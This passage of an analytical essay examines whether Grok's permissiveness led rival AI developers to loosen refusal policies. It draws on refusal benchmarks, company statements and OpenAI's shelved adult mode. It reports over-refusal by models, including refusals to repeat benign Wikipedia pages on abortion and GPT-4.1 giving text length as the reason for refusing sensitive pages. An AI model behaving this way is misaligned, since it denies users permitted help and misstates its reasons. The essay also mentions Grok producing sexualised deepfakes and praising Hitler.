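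Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, gave the company's reasons in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She wrote that OpenAI was moving from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. She argued that employees of AI companies "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. She quoted the chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the launch "a new high-water mark for us in allowing creative freedom".

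Under an opt-out, a senator who objects to pictures of themselves has to know that the option exists and ask OpenAI to apply it, whereas the old restriction covered senators automatically. Allowing political satire seems to justify that burden, since public figures have staff who can make the request. Private people need different protection because they rarely know that anyone is making pictures of them.

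OpenAI kept other limits on images. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, the system card for a later generator, describes three checks:

- One set of classifiers reads the request and blocks it if it appears to break the rules.
- Another examines any picture the user has uploaded.
- A final check looks at the finished image before the user sees it.

A developer can apply these checks and still have a loose rule on politicians. A cartoon of a senator asleep on a pile of money could pass all three checks, while a request to undress a classmate should fail the first.

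### The adult mode that never launched

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, but OpenAI then delayed this "adult mode" twice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company wanted to focus on "a higher priority for more users right now", such as gains in intelligence and personality. The spokesperson added that OpenAI still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right.

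On 25 March 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had indefinitely shelved its plan for an erotic version of ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to objections from staff, investors and advisors. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI itself said only that it wanted to study how sexual conversations and emotional attachment affect users before deciding on any product.

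OpenAI therefore hasn't ruled out the feature, but the October announcement didn't change the default. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper, reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica.

OpenAI had made the adult mode conditional on a way to tell adults from minors. In January 2026 it began a worldwide rollout of age prediction, which turns on extra protections for younger users. OpenAI has kept age prediction even though it dropped the adult mode.

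### Stricter treatment of minors

In August 2026, OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, with learning features and stronger safety protections. Common Sense Media, which had earlier rated Grok's risk to teenagers "Unacceptable", tested this version too. In October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the guardrails weren't working as OpenAI had promised. The launch counts as a tightening of the rules, but it may have made less difference to teenagers than OpenAI intended.

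OpenAI announced more measures on 16 November in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. It had already banned sexual material involving children and permanently closed the accounts of repeat offenders. Anyone who asks ChatGPT for such material now sees a warning that directs them to specialist help, and OpenAI suspends their account for 24 hours, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026).

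The company also released a classifier that looks for signs of abuse in images not previously catalogued. In early tests by partner organisations, it flagged 48% fewer images for human review while catching the same number of abusive ones. Only selected organisations can use it at first, so these results are weak evidence of what ChatGPT itself blocks.

### Meta, Google and Anthropic

The other three developers described changes in how their models behaved, with much less explanation than OpenAI gave. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected these statements from 2025 announcements and technical documents.

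Meta is the only one of these developers that gave a figure. On 5 April 2025, it said that Llama 4 "refuses less on debated political and social topics overall", and that the refusal rate had fallen from 7% for Llama 3.3, the previous model, to below 2%.

That is a drop of more than two thirds, but from a low level, perhaps because Llama 3.3 was already fairly permissive or because Meta's questions were mild. In the Oversight Board's test, Llama 4 Maverick's refusal rate for critical material was zero or 30%, depending on the kind of government. Meta's figure is best read as a comparison between two of its own models on its own questions.

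Google said in its Gemini 2.5 report that it had worked on helpfulness and following instructions, "specifically to reduce refusals" of benign requests. Its stated aim was to make the product more useful, and the passage doesn't mention political speech.

In May 2025, Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 on sensitive topics and found that the newer model engaged in more detail and "more often provided high-level information to an ambiguous request instead of refusing outright". For example, a general account of how criminals launder money through shell companies and cash businesses gives a novelist most of what she needs but is of very little use to a criminal. Anthropic can reduce refusals this way without removing anything from its list of forbidden uses.

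OpenAI took a similar approach, called "safe-completions", with GPT-5 in August 2025. The model tries to give whatever part of an answer is safe, which reduces outright refusals. This approach also makes refusals harder to count, because a cautious summary is not an outright refusal but may not be what the user asked for.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that the rules on hate speech and disinformation were still vague in 2025, even though most of the models had become more willing to answer. Mistral had little to loosen, because its models had been permissive from the start. Yet the reviewers could credit OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic with a public commitment to free expression, but not Mistral. A developer's statements about free speech are evidently a poor guide to how often its models refuse.

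### From early 2024 to late 2025

Independent tests are a better guide than developers' own statements if someone has asked similar questions more than once. The Future of Free Speech has tested three of xAI's rivals this way. In February 2024, most of the chatbots it tested refused more than 40% of its prompts. When it updated its findings in April 2025, it found that some models had become more open, and the larger test that August and September allowed a direct comparison.

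The table gives the share of prompts that each developer's model accepted.

| Developer | Arguments, 2024 | Arguments, 2025 | Posts, 2024 | Posts, 2025 | All, 2024 | All, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 100% | 0% | 58% | 36% | 73% |
| Google | 70% | 100% | 33% | 85% | 46% | 91% |
| OpenAI | 100% | 100% | 56% | 68% | 71% | 80% |

Anthropic's gain came entirely from requests to write posts in favour of a position. In early 2024, Claude would explain any of the positions but wouldn't write a post supporting any of them. Google improved on requests for both explanations and posts, and overtook OpenAI.

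Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues used more prompts in 2025 than in 2024, so some of the change could come from different questions. But the share of prompts that asked for arguments rather than posts was almost the same in both years. It was 37.5% in 2025, and it must have been 36% in 2024, because Claude accepted 36% of all prompts that year, including every request for arguments and no requests for posts.

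The 2024 percentages also suggest that the first test used only 28 prompts, ten for arguments and 18 for posts. If that is right, OpenAI's improvement from 71% to 80% could easily be chance, since one extra refusal in 2024 would have moved its score by almost four points. Anthropic went from none of 18 posts to 23 of 40, and Google from six of 18 to 34 of 40. Gains that large are very unlikely to be chance.

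The researchers sent the 2025 prompts through programming interfaces, then typed 12 of them into each chatbot by hand as a check. The refusal rates were consistent between the two methods, so the results probably also apply to ordinary users.

The Oversight Board's test partly updates the trend to 2026. Gemini 3 Flash refused at most 7% of requests for critical material about the permissive places, which is consistent with Google's higher acceptance rate. The test doesn't update the trend for Anthropic, because the Board tested Claude Sonnet 4, the same model the think tank used.

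### SpeechMap's trend for OpenAI and Anthropic

In April 2025, two months after OpenAI embraced intellectual freedom, SpeechMap found that the company's models had been growing less compliant with requests.

SpeechMap published its first ranking of developers after xAI released Grok 4 Fast that September. It placed Google seventh of 19, OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th, and described the last two as "scoring poorly". The ranking covered models from the previous six months, so it probably included GPT-5, released on 7 August. Despite any loosening by then, OpenAI still trailed most other developers on this test.

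By the 2026 update, Google had climbed to fourth. It then rose to third only because SpeechMap made Grok 4.1 Fast its judge. The German company TNG Technology Consulting, which had been third, lost 1.4 points under the new judge, while Google's score changed by less than a point. The three places Google gained earlier are better evidence that it improved relative to other developers.

Anthropic was 18th in the first ranking, 19th before the change of judge and 20th after it. The first ranking had only 19 developers and the later one had at least 20, so the drop from 18th to 19th may just reflect a larger field. The drop to 20th came from the new judge, which put Alibaba above Anthropic although neither company had released anything. The ranks show that Claude stayed near the bottom, but not that it became stricter.

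Models within a single family can also differ greatly. The table shows the share of requests that three Claude models completed without extended reasoning.

| Model | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.5% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.9% | 29.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.1% | 20.8% |

Users got full help from Opus 4.5 about twice as often as from Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's score can change a good deal when it releases a model of a different size, even if its policy stays the same.

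OpenAI's rank stayed the same when the judge changed, and its score moved by no more than a point. But SpeechMap measured big shifts for some individual models. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, fell from 82.5% to 74.6% on the same responses. Scores from different years can therefore be safely compared only if the same judge graded both. SpeechMap has kept all the old grades, which makes such comparisons possible.

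### Asking models to repeat Wikipedia

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs the same test on several models every two weeks. The test covers 421 topics, most of them taken from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, with 20 added because China censors them heavily. The researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics.

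The prompt was "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a Wikipedia page. Wikipedia is written in a neutral tone and anyone may copy it, so a refusal suggests that the subject itself triggered it. The researchers looked for refusals by searching the responses for phrases such as "I can't repeat" and for error messages.

GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. This looks like a clear loosening, and OpenAI had said that GPT-5 would refuse less.

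However, 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals were about the length of the text, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, GPT-4.1's refusal rate would be about 1.2% and GPT-5's about 1.1%, so nearly all of the apparent loosening comes from fewer refusals over length.

Length may not have triggered those complaints. Dai and colleagues retried the refused pages with shortened text, and GPT-4.1 still called some of them too long. It refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as impractically long, and also called it "sensitive", yet it repeated longer articles more than 380 times. If sensitive subjects often triggered the complaints instead, then the fall is partly real, though the figures can't show how much.

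The count also leaves out indirect refusals. GPT-5 often offered a "neutral" summary instead of repeating a page, or agreed to repeat it and stopped partway through. The researchers describe such responses as increasingly common. In February 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on Taiwan. By April it was answering with its own text, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China", a change that would register as an improvement in a count of refusals.

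ChatGPT users probably had more text blocked than GPT-5's 1.2% rate suggests. Dai and colleagues believe that ChatGPT also passes text through OpenAI's separate moderation filter, which flagged 2.4% of the pages, mostly for violence. One flagged page described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Since either the model or the filter can block a page, the combined rate with GPT-5 would be between 2.4% and 3.6%, depending on how many pages both would block.

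### Changes nobody announced

Because the test runs every two weeks, it can also pick up short-term changes. Two of the changes Dai and colleagues describe were increases in refusals. In one, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's image in the world rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025. GPT-5's rate for Israel didn't rise.

GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20% in the first week of September, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% a week later. The reasons in GPT-5's refusals were that the pages contained "potentially dangerous procedural details" or medical doses. OpenAI did not announce a change to its policy on abortion at the time.

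The percentages exaggerate these shifts because each topic had about ten pages at most. The abortion figure for GPT-5 came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Models' answers also vary between attempts. GPT-4.1 was inconsistent on 173 of the 3,121 pages, repeating them on some dates and refusing to on others.

The researchers therefore ran several prompts another 100 times each. "History of abortion" drew a refusal every time, and the page "Abortion" drew an explicit refusal 88 times and an evasion 12 times. A page on skilled workers, included for comparison, never drew either. The refusals on abortion were consistent, but the results don't show whether anyone at OpenAI had decided on them.

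These published results end in September 2025, so they can't show whether OpenAI's 2026 models kept to GPT-5's lower rate.

### Why the results for OpenAI disagree

Three measures of OpenAI's models give different results, which can all be true. On the first, the models accepted slightly more requests in 2025 than in 2024. On the second, their refusals fell by two thirds. On the third, they had been getting worse and ended up near the bottom.

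Repeating an encyclopaedia article requires no opinion or new writing, so even a cautious model will nearly always do it, whereas SpeechMap's prompts call for new and deliberately contentious writing. A developer could therefore stop its model from refusing to repeat Wikipedia articles without making it any more willing to write a polemic.

Grading matters as much, particularly for a company that is replacing refusals with partial answers. Suppose a user asks for a post against reparations and gets a balanced summary of the debate. SpeechMap would probably grade this as evasive. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accepted counterarguments as long as the model also did what the user wanted, so their verdict would depend on how much the summary argued against reparations. The Wikipedia test wouldn't count the summary as a refusal. OpenAI's move to safe completions should therefore look like the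 biggest improvement in the Wikipedia test and the smallest on SpeechMap.

The tests also cover different models. The think tank used one model from each developer, the default for paying users, while SpeechMap's ranking can include small, cheap models that refuse more.

Timing could explain some of the remaining difference. SpeechMap's finding of a decline is from April 2025, before GPT-5. The think tank's figures for OpenAI are from February 2024 and late summer 2025, the latter with GPT-5. If OpenAI's models became stricter during 2024 and looser again with GPT-5, comparing those two dates would show only the modest net gain.

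Finally, a rank is relative to other developers, so OpenAI could have become steadily more permissive through 2025 and still come 16th if most of the other 18 were already more permissive.

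## Whether Grok caused other developers to loosen

Other developers announced most of their looser rules and lower refusal rates in 2025, the year Grok went from a minor product to the third most used chatbot in the United States. xAI's permissiveness may have influenced them, but any of three other factors could have produced much the same changes without Grok: Donald Trump returned to office that year, people had been complaining about refusals since at least 2023, and developers had found better ways to train their models.

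### How a permissive rival could pull others

The most direct way Grok could push other developers to loosen is by taking their customers. If ChatGPT refuses to write an obscene roast of a senator, the user might switch to Grok for good, and OpenAI would lose a subscription or the advertising it could have shown that person.

A permissive company can also change what people regard as normal. After the first large developer to sell a flirtatious anime companion has taken most of the criticism, the next can point out that such products already exist, though this only helps if the first developer avoided serious consequences.

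Grok also gives critics of other developers a point of comparison. A politician who accuses Claude of censorship can post screenshots of Claude refusing a request and Grok fulfilling it, and Anthropic then has to explain why it refuses what a competitor allows. Before Grok, the politician had to argue about what a chatbot could reasonably write.

### When loosening pays

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to relax one rule. Let N be the number of users who meet refusals under that rule in a year, and s the share of them who would leave because of it. Let m be the yearly margin on each user, meaning revenue minus the cost of serving them. C is the legal and reputational cost that the developer expects the looser rule to add each year. Loosening pays when

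N × s × m > C

The left side is the profit the developer keeps by relaxing the rule. The figures below are invented, with N at 10 million users and m at $100.

| Share who would leave (s) | Added cost (C) | Profit kept (N × s × m) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $3 million | $1 million | Keep the rule |
| 0.5% | $3 million | $5 million | Loosen |
| 0.5% | $20 million | $5 million | Keep the rule |

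The break-even share of users leaving is C divided by N × m. If C is $3 million, that share is 0.3%, so a permissive rival that raises the actual share, s, from 0.1% to 0.5% makes loosening the rule worthwhile. If a scandal then raises C to $20 million, the break-even share rises to 2%, and the developer should keep the rule even though s is still 0.5%.

C is an expected cost, so it can jump even if a scandal would be no worse than before. A 1.5% annual chance of losing $200 million is an expected cost of $3 million a year, and a 10% chance is $20 million. A disaster at one company can therefore change another company's decision just by making the same disaster look more likely.

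The other two routes lower C. If the public has got used to sexual chatbots, launching one has fewer drawbacks for a developer. If critics can point to Grok as a comparison, keeping the rule has drawbacks too, which the developer should subtract from C.

The condition is crude because it leaves out customers who would leave over the looser rule, such as schools and employers. For a company that sells mainly to businesses, they could matter more than the users it keeps. The condition also doesn't account for where unhappy users go. They might choose Grok, a companion app or a downloadable model, so a developer could loosen its rules to keep them without Grok having much influence on the decision.

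### What to look for

C can move in either direction, and nobody outside a company can observe it, so it is easy to fit the condition to any decision afterwards. A fair test needs predictions that could fail. If Grok did much of the pulling, four things should hold:

- **Timing:** Rivals loosened after Grok offered something they refused and began to win users with it.
- **Stated reasons:** Executives mentioned Grok, competition or lost users, at least occasionally.
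- **Subjects:** Rivals loosened most where Grok differed most from them.
- **Developers:** The companies with the most users to lose moved furthest, allowing for how strict they had been.

Whether the timing fits depends on when Grok became a serious competitor. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) cites the research firm Apptopia, which put Grok's US market share at 1.9% in January 2025, 14% in December 2025 and 17.8% in January 2026. Over the year, ChatGPT's share fell from 80.9% to 52.9%, while that of Google's Gemini rose from 17.3% to 29.4%.

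The three shares add up to about 100% in both Januaries, so they seem to exclude all other chatbots. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) puts Grok slightly lower, at 15.2% of daily app users in January 2026, and ChatGPT at 45.3%, down from 69.1% a year earlier. Both sets of figures show Grok growing from a tiny share to a large one during 2025.

ChatGPT probably lost share because newcomers chose other apps, not because its users left in large numbers. Apptopia also says the market grew by 152% over the year. If that figure refers to daily users, ChatGPT had about 65% more of them in January 2026 than a year before. The analyst Nate Elliott told Reuters he suspected cross-promotion on X was the biggest reason for Grok's growth. X puts Grok in its navigation bar and bundles it with some paid subscriptions. The download data don't show how many people came to Grok because another chatbot had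 refused them.

### Political speech

The timing counts against the idea that Grok pulled other developers toward looser defaults. OpenAI committed to "intellectual freedom" on 12 February 2025, five days before xAI released Grok 3, when Grok probably had only a few per cent of the American market. Meta announced its lower refusal rate in early April, and Anthropic followed in May. Few users had left for Grok, so the idea depends on rivals having acted out of fear of losing them. They may have, since developers plan ahead and a chatbot backed by Musk's money and social network was an obvious threat.

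Meta provides the best evidence of a direct link. It wrote in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) that on political and social topics its new model "performs significantly better than Llama 3 and is comparable to Grok". It said Llama 4 responded with a strong political lean about as often as Grok, and half as often as Llama 3.3.

Meta had compared Llama with Grok on contentious questions and thought the result worth advertising. That alone doesn't show that Grok caused Meta to change Llama. The same post compares Llama 4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini on coding and reasoning, which doesn't mean those models caused Meta to teach Llama to code. But the choice of Grok does suggest some influence, because ChatGPT was far more popular and a company worried only about losing users would have had more reason to compare itself with that. Meta seems to have treated Grok as the standard for political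 openness, which is how the comparison route would work.

The comparison with Grok was mainly about political lean, though. Meta compared its new model's refusal rate only with that of its earlier model, and said its aim was to remove left-leaning bias.

Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) grouped the two companies as sellers of models that answer what other models refuse. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Axios that he didn't know why Meta "would advertise that it refuses a lot less". Meta plausibly thought that customers or politicians wanted to hear it.

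OpenAI explained its own change differently, saying the new approach fitted its long-term goal of giving users more control, according to ProPakistani's *OpenAI is Uncensoring ChatGPT to Answer More Controversial Questions* (2025).

The types of request on which other models improved fit the hypothesis better. Grok stood out most in writing one-sided posts, and all of Claude's improvement between the think tank's 2024 and 2025 tests came from such posts. Google's model improved on posts too, but it also caught up with ChatGPT and Claude on explanations, which Google had reason to do regardless of Grok.

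The prediction about developers has the least support. OpenAI had by far the most app users to lose, yet its acceptance rate rose by only 9 percentage points between the two tests, compared with 45 for Google and 37 for Anthropic. OpenAI had refused less to begin with, so its acceptance rate had less room to rise, but its change was also the smallest in proportion. Its refusal rate fell by 31%, compared with 83% for Google and 58% for Anthropic. OpenAI's small rise could also be due to chance.

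Other developers could also easily choose not to follow Grok. In 2026, Anthropic was still near the bottom of SpeechMap's ranking of developers, while xAI had made most of the top models. If enough users to matter were leaving Claude because it refused to write polemics, Anthropic either didn't know or was willing to accept it.

### Pictures of public figures

OpenAI relaxed its rule on pictures of public figures in March 2025, seven months after Grok began drawing politicians on request. That order fits the pull hypothesis, but Grok wasn't the only service drawing them. Of the three services that researchers tested during the 2024 campaign, only OpenAI's consistently kept politicians out of its pictures, so the rule change brought OpenAI closer to the rest of the market, not just to Grok.

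OpenAI's stated reasons are also weak evidence of whether Grok influenced the change. Joanne Jang defended it by citing creative freedom and the limits of what company staff should decide. A company worried about competitors might well say the same thing, since the fact that users can go elsewhere is a poor public defence of a policy. OpenAI had also just launched a much better image generator, which would have been less impressive if it refused to depict any famous person.

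xAI certainly sees images as a contest. In February 2026, one of its executives told staff that Grok had generated 6 billion images in 30 days, and said that Google had recently reported 1 billion for its own tool, Nano Banana. "So, you know, we're six times that, right?" he said, in remarks that Reuters quotes. But this was almost a year after OpenAI's change, and it shows how xAI thinks about Google, not how Google or OpenAI thinks about Grok.

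### Sexual content

If rivals had copied what made Grok most distinctive, they would have loosened most on sexual content. The dates fit this hypothesis well, since xAI launched Ani in July 2025 and Spicy mode in August, and in October OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for adults.

In between, Sam Altman spoke about the subject at least twice. At a dinner with reporters in August, he predicted that some companies would make "Japanese anime sex bots" because they believed they had found a winning product, and said OpenAI would not be one of them. He didn't name Grok, but PC Gamer's *'You will definitely see some companies go make Japanese anime sex bots'* suggests that he may have been referring to it. Grok had launched its anime companion a month earlier.

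That same month, Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI had tried to resist products that would "juice growth or revenue" but conflict with its long-term mission. Asked for an example, he said OpenAI hadn't yet put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025).

The two remarks show that Altman expected sexual content to bring in users and that he was thinking about companies prepared to sell it. Two months later he announced plans for erotica. Nolan (2025) observed in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* that the plan followed similar moves by rivals including xAI. That describes the order of events, but neither it nor the remarks establish that OpenAI changed course because of Grok. Altman could also say that he had kept his word, since written erotica is different from an animated girlfriend.

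Altman defended ChatGPT's planned adult mode on principle, writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and that society already sets boundaries for adult material, as it does with R-rated films. NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora* says that he originally proposed the mode to expand user engagement. If so, the prospect of gaining or keeping users was probably part of the decision, though those users might have gone to many places besides Grok.

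However, OpenAI never launched the feature. The announced change would have loosened its restrictions on sexual content, the area where Grok differed most from its biggest rivals.

### US politics in 2025

Political pressure explains the timing of the changes in early 2025 better than Grok's market share does. OpenAI published its new rules less than a month after Trump's inauguration. Tech Edition's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions* reports that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote the same day that he wouldn't be shocked to find "a bit of 'trying to impress the new administration'" in the timing and framing. He said all companies had an incentive to try this. OpenAI denied that politics played a part, and Brundage had not yet studied the document when he voiced his suspicion.

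The evidence about Meta is stronger because Meta changed several things besides Llama. In January 2025, it ended its third-party fact-checking programme and said it would move content moderation teams from California to Texas, partly to ease concern about "biased employees". It also dropped its diversity programmes after Trump criticised such programmes. TechRepublic's *Meta Unveils Llama 4 AI Series Featuring New Expert-Based Architecture* lists these moves alongside the Llama announcement. Heise's *Model Specs* adds that Meta agreed to pay Trump $25 million over its suspension of his accounts.

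Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Axios that the changes to Llama were "a pretty blatant ideological play". Hanna is a critic of Meta, and Axios does not indicate that she had inside knowledge of the decision. But Meta was rewriting its moderation rules and rearranging its staff to suit a new government, so it hardly needed Grok's example to make Llama refuse fewer political questions.

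In July 2025, the Trump administration went further and announced that the federal government would contract only for language models that were "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". Dai and colleagues cite this policy and OpenAI's February announcement as examples of how rules can shift with politics. The July policy came too late to explain the changes OpenAI and Meta had already made, but it gave developers a new financial reason to keep loosening their rules.

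If OpenAI gave in to political pressure, some of that pressure came from Musk, who owns a competitor. ProPakistani names him, along with the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, among the critics who accused AI companies of controlling information. Musk had also described his planned AI as "truth-seeking" since 2023. Yet he was making these arguments before Grok existed and could have continued without it. Grok gave him an example to point to, but nobody can say how much that example added to the pressure.

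Politics can also make a model stricter. GPT-5 began refusing some pages about abortion in September 2025, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill letting people sue anyone who sends abortion medication by post. Dai and colleagues note the timing but do not claim that the bill caused the refusals. Political pressure is also a poor explanation for OpenAI's plan for erotica, because several American states were passing or proposing laws that made adult content harder to offer.

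### Complaints, training and open models

Some reasons to loosen have nothing to do with Grok or Trump, such as the fact that many refusals were annoying. OpenAI removed certain warning messages from ChatGPT in February 2025, and Mishra's *ChatGPT Loosens Restrictions* reports that Laurentia Romaniuk, who works on model behaviour at OpenAI, described the aim as cutting "gratuitous or unexplained denials". OpenAI told TechCrunch that the change was cosmetic and wouldn't affect ChatGPT's answers. But needless or unexplained refusals are worth reducing even if they don't drive users away.

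After an embarrassment in early 2024, Google had more reason than most developers to look less heavy-handed. Its image generator had produced Black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Axios attributes this to blunt instructions meant to counteract bias, and says that Meta had the same problem. Although these were inaccurate pictures rather than refusals, they gave critics a vivid example of a developer's caution making its product worse. Grok couldn't make images until that August. The episode may help explain why Google had cut its refusals furthest by late 2025.

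Better training lowers C directly. If a model is better at recognising harmless requests or giving safe partial answers, the developer can refuse less without much extra risk. This fits how Anthropic, Google and OpenAI described their newer models. Yu and colleagues offer weak support. They found that Chinese and Western models almost never refused requests about challenged books, and they read this as a sign of a shared design philosophy. Chinese developers had little reason to care about Trump or what American conservatives thought of Grok.

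The training explanation also accounts for the difference between subjects, which is hard to explain with the pull hypothesis. Teaching a model to write a post against reparations doesn't seem to have been especially hard, but teaching ChatGPT to write erotica was, according to people familiar with the work. The Next Web reports that when OpenAI's engineers used training data with sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. OpenAI may have loosened its limits on politics but not on sex partly because political content was easier to allow safely.

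Demand for sexual and romantic chatbots doesn't depend on Grok either. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* says OpenAI's October announcement followed a trend known for years. About one in five American adults have used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner, according to a Brigham Young University institute cited in Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). Axios also reports that VHS beat Betamax in home video partly because Sony restricted adult recordings on Betamax. An executive who knew that history could have seen the commercial case for erotica without Ani's example.

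With Grok, a large, well-known company was willing to sell mature content. Until then the market had mostly belonged to small firms, and their experience wasn't encouraging. The image platform Civitai deliberately allowed mature content at its launch and had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has also invested in OpenAI. According to Fortune, Civitai learned "the hard way" that such content is not an easy way to make money.

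Permissive open models, such as Mistral's, also compete with the major developers' models. Anyone who can download one can get a polemic from it regardless of OpenAI's rules, which weakens the case for refusing to write one. These models probably matter more to programmers choosing a model to build on than to people who just want an app. Meta's Llama competes for those programmers, so Meta had reason to watch Mistral as well as Grok.

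### Whether January 2026 made rivals stricter

The wave of sexualised edits in January 2026 should have raised C for every developer considering adult content. It seems to have done so most clearly for OpenAI's adult mode. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* cites a Financial Times report that the plan worried investors, particularly amid the controversy over Grok's deepfake nudes. Axios writes that Grok had "spooked" investors. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* links their worries to the bans and threats of legal action xAI was facing.

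This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Axios and Thubron covered the same decision after the Financial Times broke the story, and neither identifies an investor. But the reported reasoning closely matches the inequality. According to The Next Web, some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". In other words, they thought N × s × m was small and C was large.

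The Grok scandal can't fully explain the retreat. OpenAI first planned to launch the mode in December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. The surge on X began only on 29 December, so the first delay almost certainly had other causes.

OpenAI's system for predicting users' ages reportedly had an error rate above 10%, which the company called standard for the industry. If the system mistook a tenth of minors for adults, 100,000 of every million teenage users would have access to erotica. OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and one of its advisers warned that the chatbot could become a "sexy suicide coach". At least one senior employee left over the plan to allow erotica.

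OpenAI was also narrowing its business. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, told staff in March that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business users. The company closed its video app, Sora, in the same week that it shelved the adult mode. Sora wasn't an erotic product, so a change of strategy might have ended both. But Axios points out that the consumer products were also creating legal and reputational risk, and that Sora had drawn criticism from deepfake experts. If OpenAI dropped risky products to please business customers, it may have been responding to scandal as well as changing strategy.

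The scandal doesn't seem to have driven many users away from Grok, at least at first. VKTR reports that daily downloads of the app rose from around 500,000 in late December to almost a million in early January, as the news broke. OpenAI shelved its plan even though a competitor could have concluded from this that notoriety attracts customers. Its decision suggests that it cared more about lawsuits, investors and business customers than about winning over people who wanted what Grok offered.

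The futurist Tracey Follows expects other big companies that sell to businesses to make the same choice as OpenAI and leave the adult market to smaller firms. "It's not worth it," she told Axios. Her prediction is only a forecast, and OpenAI's decision alone can't show that Google, Meta or Anthropic dropped any plans because of Grok.

Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, but the scandal had no obvious chilling effect on what rival models would say about politics. In March 2026, Gemini 3 Flash still refused very few requests to criticise democratic governments. Developers may have decided that xAI's prompt was to blame and that their own looser rules didn't carry the same risk.

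### The best case on each side

The argument that Grok mattered doesn't require many users to have switched to it. With the invented numbers above, losing three users in a thousand would be enough to justify loosening a rule, and public data on market share could not detect so small a loss. Companies rarely admit to copying a rival, so we should expect only a few hints. Meta published a comparison with Grok on the same subject where it claimed to have improved. Altman spoke of the temptation to "juice growth" a month after Ani appeared, then announced erotica while ChatGPT was losing market share. On this view, Grok's main effect was to show large companies that they could sell permissiveness openly.

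A sceptic can reply that if Grok's effect is too small to see, there is little reason to be confident that it exists. The political loosening began before Grok had many users, and the company with the most to lose moved least. Each big change also has at least one other sufficient explanation. Google had been embarrassed by its images, Meta was courting a new government, and OpenAI's picture rule had been stricter than much of the market. The sceptic's case is weakest on Meta's decision to compare itself with Grok, which does not follow from any of those explanations.

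The sceptic has the better argument about whether Grok caused the general fall in refusals. Grok plausibly had some influence on Meta's political changes and OpenAI's plan for erotica, though probably not enough to have produced either by itself.

Developers could measure for themselves how many users they lose because of refusals. OpenAI could relax a rule for a random sample of users and see whether more of them were still using ChatGPT three months later than in a comparison group. It may already have done this, but it has no reason to publish the result. App-tracking data could show whether people who stopped using ChatGPT took up Grok, but not whether a refusal had come first.

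That would show whether refusals drove users away, but not why executives acted. The best evidence of their reasons would be internal documents from before each decision, especially any that list Grok among the reasons or describe what the company expected to lose by staying strict. A proper test of deterrence would also require knowing which sexual or image features Google, Meta and Anthropic were planning in December 2025, and which of them they had dropped by the spring.
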